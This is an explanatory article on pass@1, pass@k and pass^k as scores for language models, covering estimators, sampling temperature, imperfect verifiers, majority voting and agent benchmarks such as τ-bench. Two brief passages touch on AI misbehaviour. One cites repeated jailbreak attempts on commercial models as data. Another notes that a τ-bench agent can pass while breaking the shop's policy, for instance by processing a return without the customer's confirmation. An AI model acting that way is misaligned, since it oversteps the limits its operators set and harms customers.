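# Pass@k and pass@1 as measures of reasoning ability

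## How pass@1 and pass@k are defined and computed

Pass@1 and pass@k are scores for language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as coding tasks with unit tests or competition mathematics with a known final number. Pass@1 is the probability that one sampled attempt is correct, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct, averaged in the same way. Researchers on code generation introduced both scores, and others have since applied them to mathematics, science questions and software agents. Two scores are needed because a language model's output is random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another.

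### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Sampling means drawing the next token at random from that distribution. The temperature, T, divides the scores before the softmax is applied (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, 2025). If there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first would have a 73% chance of coming next at T = 1, 99.3% at T = 0.2 and 62% at T = 2. At T = 0 the model always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Evaluators often trim the distribution too. For example, "top-p 0.95" means sampling only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

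Many models now write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the final answer. One unlikely token early in that text can change all the reasoning that follows, so two attempts at the same problem may differ in method and not just in wording.

### Attempts, selection and refinement

Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question, as opposed to training the model. Researchers measure it in attempts, model calls, tokens, operations or money. A single attempt can use a lot of compute if the chain of thought is long, so a pass@1 score alone does not show how much compute was used.

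The simplest way to use more compute on a question is to sample more independent attempts, each given only the question. A system that must return one answer then has to select among them. Majority voting (also called self-consistency, maj@k or cons@k) returns the most frequent answer. Best-of-N returns the answer that a verifier scores highest. A verifier is anything that judges an attempt, such as unit tests, an answer key, a proof checker or another model. If the verifier is the same answer key or test suite that decides the final score, the method is called oracle selection, and pass@k is exactly its accuracy with k attempts.

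Pass@k and majority-vote accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Then 100 attempts will almost certainly include a correct one, so pass@100 is close to 1, but the majority vote will nearly always be wrong.

In refinement, the model revises an earlier attempt, with or without outside feedback such as the output of a failed test. Each revision depends on the answer it revises, so the formula for five independent attempts does not apply to a chain of five revisions.

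### One success rate per problem

Fix the model, the temperature, the grader and the harness (the program around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control of its steps). Every problem then has a success rate p, the chance that one attempt at it passes. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that p belongs to the problem and the system together: for a fixed task it is a fixed, generally unknown number, but another agent may have a quite different p on the same task. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so for one problem

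pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With k = 1 this is just p. The benchmark score is the average of the expression over all problems. (The probability that all k attempts succeed is a separate score, pass^k.)

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) includes three Python problems on which its model, Codex, had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula converts these rates into the following scores.

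| Problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 84.5% | over 99.9% |
| Decode a string scrambled in groups of three | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| Average | 35.8% | 63.1% | 79.8% |

The first problem contributes nothing to the rise from 10 attempts to 100, and the second and third account for nearly all of it. A problem with p = 1/k has about a 63% chance of being solved within k attempts. If p is a tenth of that, the chance is about 10%, and if p is ten times that, success is nearly certain. So pass@k is roughly the share of problems with p above 1/k. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) give the exact version in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*. They define a problem's hardness as the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance of success, and they prove that one more attempt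 after k adds most on problems whose hardness equals k.

The choice of k is partly a matter of taste. In *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe pass@1 as measuring what a user gets from a single query, and pass@k as crediting any correct solution the model can produce, however rare. They stop at k = 32, arguing that a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck. This concern applies to some benchmarks. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing has a p of about 0.001 and a pass@1,000 of about 63%. Strictly speaking, this is a verifier error, because the verifier checks only the final number and not the reasoning.

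### Two models that tie at pass@1

Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% at pass@1. The first model's score rises to 75% at pass@2 and about 99.9% (1 − 0.5^10) at pass@10, while the second's stays at 50%.

These two models are the extremes because 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave in p. For a given average success rate, pass@k is highest when every problem has the same p and lowest when the model always solves some problems and never solves the rest. Every other model with 50% at pass@1 therefore scores between 50% and 99.9% at pass@10. Pass@1 gives the average of p but not its spread, which determines how much retries help. The first model is far more useful to someone who can reliably check answers. The two are equally good on average for someone who can ask only once and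 has no way to check, though the second has the advantage of always failing on the same problems.

Milletarì and Kundu found a similar pattern when they compared a model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after reinforcement fine-tuning (training that rewards successful attempts) on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks for agents. Training raised the mean pass rate in all five of the benchmark's scenarios, by 4 to 14.5 percentage points. The difference was no longer statistically significant by pass@5, and the two versions were almost indistinguishable by pass@20. This suggests that training raised p mostly on tasks the model could already solve occasionally. Milletarì and Kundu caution that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model and neither predicts nor limits what further training might achieve.

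### From ranked search to independent samples

*SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) brought to code generation the idea of scoring a system by how many problems it solves within a budget of tries. The task was to translate pseudocode into C++ programs, line by line. A translation model proposed up to 100 candidates for each line. A search then tried whole programs from most to least probable, compiling each one and running it on a set of public tests, until a program passed or the budget ran out. The main score was the "success rate at B", the fraction of test programs for which the system produced an accepted program within B trials. This rate was 25.6% when the system tried only the most likely translation, and 44.7% with a budget of 100 trials. A follow-up on the same data, *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020), kept the measure, counting one compilation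 and one run of the tests as an attempt.

Pass@k developed from this measure but differs from it. Kulal and colleagues took candidates from a ranked list, so the candidates were not independent samples with a shared probability of success p, and the list could run out. On one of their two test sets, 44.8% of the programs had at least one line with no correct candidate, which capped the score at 55.2% for any budget. Their system could use public tests to guide its search, but it had to submit one final program, which was graded on hidden tests as well.

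Chen and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, applied the measure to large language models in 2021 under the name pass@k and credited Kulal's group with it. Until then, most people had scored generated code by its textual similarity to a reference solution, typically with BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that comes from machine translation. But different programs can do the same job, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores than right ones. In their version, the attempts are independent samples from the model, and an attempt is correct if it passes the unit tests. A problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct, so nobody has to choose among the attempts.

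### The unbiased estimator

Since p is unknown, an evaluator has to estimate pass@k from n attempts at a problem, of which c passed. The obvious method is to draw exactly k attempts and record whether any passed. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 attempts per problem, for values of k up to 100, and used all of them in the estimate.

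Imagine picking k of the n attempts at random, without putting any back. There are C(n, k) ways to do so, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of these choices, C(n − c, k) consist of failures only. The share that contains at least one success is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and this is the estimate. The reason it is right on average is short. Any k of the n attempts, chosen without looking at the results, are themselves k independent attempts, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The estimator averages over every such choice, and an average of things that each have the correct expected value has the correct expected value too. Chen and colleagues prove the same thing by algebra. The number of successes i follows a binomial distribution, and the product C(n, i) · C(n − i, k) / C(n, k) simplifies to C(n − k, i). The expected share of all-failure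 choices then becomes (1 − p)^k multiplied by the probabilities of a binomial distribution over the other n − k attempts, which sum to one.

With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts from the ten and 56 ways to choose three from the eight failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 0.533. Substituting the observed success rate, 2/10, for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a plug-in estimate of 1 − 0.8^3 = 0.488. The two estimates differ only in the chance of three failures, which is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 in the first and 8/10 × 8/10 × 8/10 in the second. The plug-in estimate in effect draws attempts with replacement, so it can count the same failed attempt more than once.

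The unbiased estimator is right on average, but it can be further off than the plug-in estimator for a single set of attempts. In this example, if the true p is 0.2, the true pass@3 is 0.488, which is exactly the plug-in estimate. But ten attempts at such a problem do not always produce two successes. Averaged over all possible counts, the unbiased estimate is 0.488 and the plug-in estimate is 0.451. This is again because the formula bends downward, so a count that is too low reduces the plug-in estimate more than an equally large error upward raises it. With 100 attempts instead of ten, the plug-in average rises to 0.484. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is above 5k, so a laboratory using the plug-in estimator can make its model look better just by drawing more samples. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) points out that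 for pass^k the bias is in the opposite direction and makes the model look better than it is.

If no attempt succeeds, the unbiased estimator gives zero for every k, even though p may not be zero. A problem with p = 0.01 will show no success in ten attempts about 90% of the time. The estimator also needs at least k attempts per problem, which takes a lot of compute when k is 1,000. When there are too few attempts, Tironi and colleagues assume that the success rates across a benchmark follow a smooth distribution (a mixture of Beta distributions), fit it to the counts, and compute the scores from the fit. They tested this on the average of pass@1 through pass@60, using ten attempts per problem and an 80-attempt estimate as the reference. The fit had a mean error of 2.86 percentage points, compared with 5.13 for the plug-in formula. They recommend using the unbiased estimator once k attempts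 are available.

### Averaging in the wrong order

A much larger error comes from averaging the success rate over all the problems first and then applying the formula once to that average. For the two models that tie at pass@1, this gives a pass@10 of 1 − 0.5^10 = 99.9% for both, but the correct value for the second model is 50%.

The Codex results show how large the pooling error can be on real data. Codex's pass@1 was 28.8%, which gives 96.7% when put into the formula with k = 10, but Chen and colleagues measured a pass@10 of 46.8%. The error is about 50 points, whereas the plug-in bias in the worked example was under four. It is also in the opposite direction, because pooling treats all problems as equally hard, and that assumption makes pass@k as high as it can be for a given pass@1. With a million attempts per problem, the plug-in bias would almost vanish, but the pooling error would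 not shrink, because pooling discards which problems the successes came from. For the same reason, nobody can calculate a model's pass@10 from a published pass@1.

The correct order is to estimate pass@k for each problem and then average the estimates, as Milletarì and Kundu prescribe. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes the same procedure for its curves, which applies the estimator to each task rather than to a pool of all completions.

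### HumanEval and Codex

Chen and colleagues released HumanEval, the benchmark that made pass@k standard, with their paper. It has 164 Python problems, each with a function signature, a description in words and unit tests (7.7 on average). The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex was trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which already included solutions to existing exercise sets. The scores in the paper are now out of date, but comparing them with one another is still instructive.

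With one sample per problem, the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of the problems, while GPT-3, a general model without the special training on code, solved none. With 100 samples per problem, Codex solved 70.2% according to the abstract, but 72.3% according to the results table. Codex-S, a version further trained on correctly implemented standalone functions, solved 37.7% with one sample. Chen and colleagues reported that with 100 samples, Codex-S solved 77.5% when the system used the unit tests to choose a sample, and 44.5% when it instead returned the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average log-probability per token, which requires no tests.

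For about a third of the benchmark (33 percentage points), Codex-S wrote a correct function somewhere among its 100 samples, but selecting a sample by the model's own probabilities missed it. Chen and colleagues were considering an autocomplete tool that shows the user one suggestion and has no tests to run. The relevant score for such a tool is 44.5%. It could reach 77.5% if someone supplied perfect tests for every request.

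Chen and colleagues also ran Codex on APPS, a set of competition-style problems that include three example inputs and outputs in the statement. A system can legitimately use these examples to select among its samples by discarding programs that fail them. On the introductory problems, plain pass@1, the model's accuracy on a first answer with no selection, was 4.1%. Drawing 1,000 samples, keeping those that passed the three examples and then scoring one of them gave 22.8%, which was higher than plain pass@100, at 20.2%. Chen and colleagues labelled this "filtered pass@1". The label is accurate, but a reader who saw only "pass@1" would not know that the score relied on 1,000 samples.

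### Why the best temperature depends on k

For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Chen and colleagues explained that higher temperatures produce more varied attempts, and pass@k needs only one of them to work. *CarBoN* (2025), a paper on best-of-N sampling, compares drawing many samples at a low temperature to buying 100 lottery tickets with the same number. At temperature 0, with no other source of randomness, a model solves a given problem either always or never, as Orly and colleagues note, so p is 0 or 1 and pass@100 equals pass@1.

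Diversity does not fully explain why the best temperature might change with k, though. Jeong (2026) starts *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* from the fact that, for a single problem, 1 − (1 − p)^k rises with p for every k. The temperature that gives the highest p is therefore best for any number of attempts. Varied attempts help on that problem only insofar as they raise p, the total probability of a correct attempt. If the best temperature for a whole benchmark changes with k, it must be because problems respond to temperature differently.

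Jeong gives an example with two equally common kinds of problem. On the easy kind, p falls with temperature, as 0.60 − 0.30T. On the hard kind, it rises, as 0.25 + 0.15T. For a single attempt, the loss on the easy problems outweighs the gain on the hard ones, so the best setting is T = 0, with a pass@1 of 42.5%. With ten attempts, the easy problems are almost always solved at any setting and nearly all the remaining failures are on the hard ones, so the optimum rises to about T = 0.67. At that temperature, pass@10 is 99.0%, against 97.2% at T = 0, while pass@1 drops to 37.5%. The optimum can also fall as k grows. Jeong constructs a case in which it is T = 1 for one attempt, falls to 0.72 for three and approaches 0.42 as k increases further. The rise in Codex therefore reflects how that model's success on hard problems changed with temperature, and the result could differ for another model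 or benchmark.

Measurements on more recent models support the view that different problems are best sampled at different temperatures. Wu and colleagues sampled four small Qwen3 models at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, with 1,024 attempts per problem at every setting above zero. For the 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy barely changed with temperature, but pass@1,024 on the 2025 AIME did. The model solved some problems at one temperature but not at another, and counting a problem as solved if it was solved at any temperature added 7.3 points on average over five benchmarks. Pooling temperatures also uses about twelve times as many attempts, which could have explained the gain, but on the AIME problems, the model solved nothing in 13,312 attempts at a single temperature that it had not solved in 1,024. The evidence on individual problems is weaker. In the example they highlight, the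 model solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts at a given temperature would still fail about one time in seven.

Comparing two models at one shared temperature is therefore risky. Codex-S did best at T = 0 for pass@1 and at T = 1 for pass@100. For every k above 1, its best temperature was slightly higher than Codex's, possibly because its extra training had narrowed the range of programs it wrote. Comparing the two at T = 0.2 for every k would have lowered Codex-S's scores at large k, and a reader could have mistaken the flatter curve for a lack of ability. Le and colleagues compute all their scores at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95. This is convenient, but when two curves cross at a shared setting, the cause may be the setting rather than the models.

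Using a single temperature for every k lowers performance moderately, at least for the four models that Orly and colleagues tested. They typically sampled 1,500 attempts per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Every fixed temperature fell about 10% short of the best possible mixture of temperatures at some value of k, and choosing one temperature for each k recovered most of the loss. The temperatures should be chosen on a separate set of problems, because picking the best of many on the test problems would inflate the score. The separate set need not match the test closely. When Orly and colleagues distorted the mix of easy and hard problems used for tuning, even severe distortions reduced performance by less than 10% in roughly nine cases out of ten.

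## Repeated sampling when the verifier makes mistakes

With 100 samples per problem, Codex-S generated correct answers to far more problems than it could select correct answers for. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) used up to 10,000 samples per problem.

### Large Language Monkeys

Brown and colleagues gave two Llama 3 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 school-level word problems from GSM8K, 128 harder problems from MATH, 130 theorems written in the proof language Lean, and the programming problems of CodeContests. On a fifth benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real issues from GitHub repositories, they ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct inside an agent framework. They limited it to 250 attempts per issue because each attempt is a whole session of reading and editing code.

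Coverage (another name for pass@k) rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Some very weak models gained the most. Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 82.9% on MATH with 100 samples and 98.44%, or 126 of the 128 problems, with 10,000.

A new word problem has no answer key, so Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of choosing one answer from the pool: a majority vote, the answer that a reward model (a network trained to score answers) rated highest, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. On MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised accuracy from 40.50% to 41.41% for the method that improved most, while coverage rose by more than 15 points. The abstract places the plateau in accuracy beyond several hundred samples, and the main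 text places it at about 100. The gain of less than one point after the first 100 samples fits the lower figure better.

These models are now old, but the gap still exists. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, sampled 16 responses from each of three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer was among the 16 responses in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was present 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%), so better selection could have fixed those errors. The 2024 gap was much wider, partly because of the number of samples, since coverage in the 2026 study would have risen further with 10,000.

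### Why coverage follows a power law

Brown and colleagues found that coverage c often fits log c ≈ ak^b, where a and b are negative constants for a given model and benchmark. Once coverage is high, −log c is nearly the same as the share of problems still unsolved, so that share falls as a power of k. The fit is loose in some cases, notably for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on the Lean theorems.

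This is odd, because on any single problem the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculated from the same MATH samples that ten attempts solve 61% of the problems and leave 39% unsolved. After 100 attempts, 17% were still unsolved, whereas the figure would have been 0.39^10, or about 0.008%, if every problem were equally hard.

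Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the discrepancy by the spread of p across problems. Since pass@k is roughly the share of problems with p above 1/k, the unsolved share is roughly the share with p below 1/k. How fast the unsolved share shrinks as k grows depends on how many problems have p close to zero. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^k is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is about 9% for ten attempts and 1% for 100. The failure rate on the whole benchmark then follows a power law with exponent −1, even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially.

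More generally, if the density of p near zero behaves like C·p^(b−1), with b now positive, the unsolved share approaches C·Γ(b)·k^(−b), where Γ(b) is constant for a given b. With b = 0.3, for instance, ten times as many attempts would only halve the unsolved share. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the unsolved share implies a density of this form near zero.

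They checked this on the Pythia models' MATH samples and on repeated attempts to jailbreak commercial models (get them to comply with harmful requests). The failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts on individual problems and prompts, while the average failure rate followed a power law, except in the attacks on Llama 3 8B, where it fell faster than any power law. Every prompt had worked on that model within the budget, so no group of prompts had success rates close enough to zero to slow the fall in the average.

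*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that as k grows, coverage approaches the share of problems with p above zero. If a model gives every possible text some probability, that share is 100%, whatever the model's ability. Coverage is therefore informative only for a stated number of attempts. The Pythia models, for example, solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts per problem.

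### What an imperfect verifier does

The last problems to enter the coverage figure are the ones on which the model is nearly always wrong, and here a verifier's mistakes matter most. Suppose a verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and a system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something. Each attempt ends in one of three ways:

- The answer is correct and the verifier accepts it, with probability pt.
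- The answer is wrong and the verifier accepts it, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The verifier rejects the answer, and the system tries again with the same probabilities as before.

Rejections only cause delay, so the first accepted answer is correct with probability

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

This expression does not depend on the number of attempts. If the system may make at most N attempts, its chance of returning a correct answer is the same fraction multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which is 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = pt + (1 − p)f. Iyengar shows that choosing at random among all the accepted answers gives the same result.

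If a verifier never rejects a correct answer (t = 1) and accepts 2% of wrong ones (f = 0.02), the limit on a problem with p = 0.05 is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.019), or 72%. With p = 0.01, it is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0198), or 34%.

| Attempts allowed | Pass@k, p = 0.05 | Correct answer returned, p = 0.05 | Pass@k, p = 0.01 | Correct answer returned, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
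| 10 | 40.1% | 37.0% | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 72.4% | 63.4% | 31.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 72.5% | over 99.9% | 33.6% |

With ten attempts the verifier looks almost perfect, so a test with so few attempts would not reveal the problem. The plateau soon follows. Even on a question the model can never solve, this verifier accepts a wrong answer after 50 attempts on average (1/f), which ends the search.

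The formula is easier to use as odds. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are p/(1 − p) multiplied by t/f, so this verifier improves the odds fiftyfold. For accepted answers to be right 99% of the time when p = 0.01, the verifier would have to improve the odds 9,801-fold, which means accepting only about one wrong answer in 10,000. Rejecting correct answers does less harm. If f is zero, it only increases the number of attempts needed. Otherwise, it also lowers the limit. Reducing t from 1 to 0.5, for example, lowers the 72% above to 57%.

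All this assumes that t and f are fixed for a given problem and that the attempts are independent. f varies a lot between problems because some have much better tests than others.

### Weak tests and weak models

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect on real code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the original unit tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, another set of simple Python tasks, as the verifier. They then checked whether the accepted programs were correct using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests. On HumanEval, they drew at least 200 samples per task from each model.

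One task asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen wrote a version that also rounds every number down to an integer. The original tests contain only integers, so the function passes, but it fails when a test includes a decimal.

The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Drawing more samples does not change this share, so a weak model cannot catch up with a strong one if its accepted answers are correct less often than the strong model's single attempts. Several of the models that Stroebl and colleagues tested were in this position relative to GPT-4o.

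Brown and colleagues had reported the opposite, that weaker models with many samples outperformed GPT-4o's single attempt on every task they tried. The two findings are compatible because, in *Large Language Monkeys*, the tests or answer key used to pick the winning attempt also graded it, so an incorrect program that passed the tests counted as a success. The result holds for the Lean theorems, where no incorrect proof passes. For code, it depends on how good the tests are. Stroebl and colleagues found that tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect, so better tests would shrink it.

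Weak models do badly here even if their wrong answers pass no more often than those of strong models, because a low p is enough to lower the odds that an accepted answer is correct. Their wrong answers actually seem to pass less often. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that f, the share of wrong programs that pass the original tests, rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models get stronger. At p = 0.9 and f = 0.31, 97% of accepted answers are correct, compared with only 88% at p = 0.1 and f = 0.015. "False positive rate" can mean either quantity, so a reader has to check which one a paper reports.

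More attempts can even do net harm if wrong answers are penalized. Stroebl and colleagues model a benchmark in which 58% of tasks are easy (p = 0.87) and 42% are hard (p = 0.13), with t = 1 and f = 0.25, values they took from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. On the first attempt, the system returns a correct program 56% of the time and a wrong one 11% of the time. After two rejections, the task is almost certainly hard, and a third attempt has a 15% chance of producing a correct program and a 21% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one, the system should stop after two attempts, even if computation is free. In their experiments with real samples, when the penalty was four times the reward, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted.

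### What majority voting converges to

Majority voting needs no verifier, but its accuracy is also limited. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the vote eventually always returns the model's most probable answer. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) states that with unlimited samples, voting is right if the correct answer is the single most likely one and wrong otherwise. Over a benchmark, accuracy therefore converges to the share of problems whose most common answer is correct.

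Suppose the correct answer to a problem has a probability of 20% and no wrong answer has more than 10%. With enough samples, voting will get this problem right, although a single attempt would usually be wrong. In the earlier example, where the correct answer had 30% and one wrong answer had 50%, voting does worse than a single attempt, because it settles on the wrong answer while a single attempt is right 30% of the time. On MATH, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a coverage of 98%, Iyengar puts the majority vote at about 43%, so for more than half of the problems the model could produce the correct answer but gave another one more often.

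The number of samples a majority vote needs depends on the most common answer's lead over the runner-up. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Google's Minerva model, noted that voting accuracy levels off while pass@k keeps rising. It estimated that about 4 divided by the square of the lead, expressed as a fraction, is enough samples to identify the most common answer with 95% confidence. A lead of 50 percentage points takes at most 16 samples, one of 10 points at most 400, and one of 5 points at most 1,600. Most of the gain comes early, from problems where one answer has a large lead. Problems with smaller leads need more samples, and when a wrong answer is slightly ahead, extra samples make the vote more likely to pick it. Accuracy can therefore fall while coverage rises, as Bay and Yearick point out.

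### Reward models and judges

A reward model can in principle pick out a correct answer that appears only once, which voting cannot. But a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model badly overrates. Di, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Best-of-Majority* that in the worst case this makes best-of-N get worse as N grows. They also prove that voting can keep failing however many samples it gets, even when the votes are weighted by exact scores. Both proofs use specially constructed cases, so they do not show how often either failure happens. They propose discarding infrequent answers, then taking the highest-scoring one that remains, but this also discards the rarest correct answers.

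With a fixed pool of samples, accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the selector. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment with 32 sampled answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time, the majority vote 45.5%, and a perfect verifier's choice 77.2%, which is pass@32. A verifier that checked only the answer's format scored 21.3%, about the same as picking at random.

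Better verifiers can close much of the gap. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 reward models and language-model judges into a system called Weaver. Weaver estimates each verifier's reliability, mostly from how their verdicts agree, and needs correct answers for only 1% of the questions. The team drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B on four benchmarks, including MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

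| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked single reward model | 78.2% | 49.7% | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Pass@100 | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

So the plateau that Brown and colleagues found was partly due to the selectors they used. It is less clear how well Weaver works in other settings. When Iyengar applied Weaver's released scores to a larger set of GPQA questions, answered by the older Llama 3.1 70B, the top-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time. Using a single judge to accept or reject answers did better, at 46% to 49%.

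Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's analysis of eight judges on MATH-500, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. At those rates, the first accepted answer to a problem with p = 0.05 would be correct only 9% of the time. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine barely changed accuracy. On GPQA, the judges' errors overlapped less, and the extra calls raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 samples.

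### When pass@k is a performance figure

Pass@k is the accuracy a user would get with a verifier that is available when the question comes up and accepts no wrong answers. Proof checkers meet both conditions. If a model proves a Lean theorem once in 10,000 attempts, the checker will identify that proof, so finding it takes only computation. A complete set of tests would identify correct code in the same way.

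Real test suites can both accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same code. On CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they could check had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite also depends on having the benchmark's own tests. A programmer with a new bug may have only the tests that failed to catch it, in which case 56% is an upper bound on the success rate they can expect.

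When the verifier is an answer key, as in GSM8K and MATH, pass@k is always an upper bound, because someone who already has the answers doesn't need the model to find them. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues report the best of five attempts as an upper bound on what a model could achieve with better training or a better verifier.

Even as a ceiling on what a verifier could achieve, pass@k can mislead on multiple-choice questions. On GPQA, GPT-4o averaged 48.1% on single attempts and 74.2% on the best of five. The best reasoning model in the study, o3-mini, averaged 77.7% on single attempts, so Balachandran and colleagues infer that a model trained to pick GPT-4o's best answer would nearly match it. But GPQA questions have four options, so five random guesses would include the right answer 76.3% of the time (1 − 0.75^5), more often than GPT-4o's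 five attempts did.

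## Succeeding every time and succeeding once

A perfect verifier is little help when the attempt has consequences. If an agent refunds the wrong order, the money has already moved by the time a verifier checks the result, and a company can't hold ten conversations with the same customer and keep the best one. For work like this, the useful score is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed.

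### τ-bench and pass^k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a benchmark of customer-service tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, GPT-4 plays a customer who follows hidden instructions. For example, one customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but if the shop allows only the return or the exchange, wants whichever saves more money. The agent has a policy document to follow and tools for looking up and changing records. An attempt succeeds if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the facts the customer asked for. The agent's intermediate steps are not checked, so it can pass even if it breaks the shop's policy by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm.

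For a task with success rate p, pass^k is p^k, and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. If c of n trials succeeded, the unbiased estimate for the task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

which is the share of all possible choices of k trials that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten trials and k = 3, it is 56/120, or 46.7%. This is the same counting argument as for pass@k, with successes in place of failures.

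GPT-4o, the best model in the study, succeeded on 61.2% of the retail tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8 was under 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.612^8) if every task had been equally hard, and 61.2% if GPT-4o had always solved some tasks and never the rest. So the model solved some tasks reliably and many others only some of the time. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1, so much of the variation came from the customer's choice of words.

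A spread in p raises pass^k and lowers pass@k. Of the two models that tie at 50% on pass@1, the erratic one has a 50% chance on every problem, so it succeeds in all ten attempts only 0.1% of the time. The steady one always solves the same half of the problems, so its pass^10 is 50%, but its pass@10 is lower than the erratic model's.

### Agents in 2026

The original τ-bench domains no longer separate the best models well. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako et al., 2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 90.7% on airline tasks and 84.5% on retail. It scored 99.4% on telecom, a domain that Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, added later. These scores are averages over three trials, so they correspond to pass@1.

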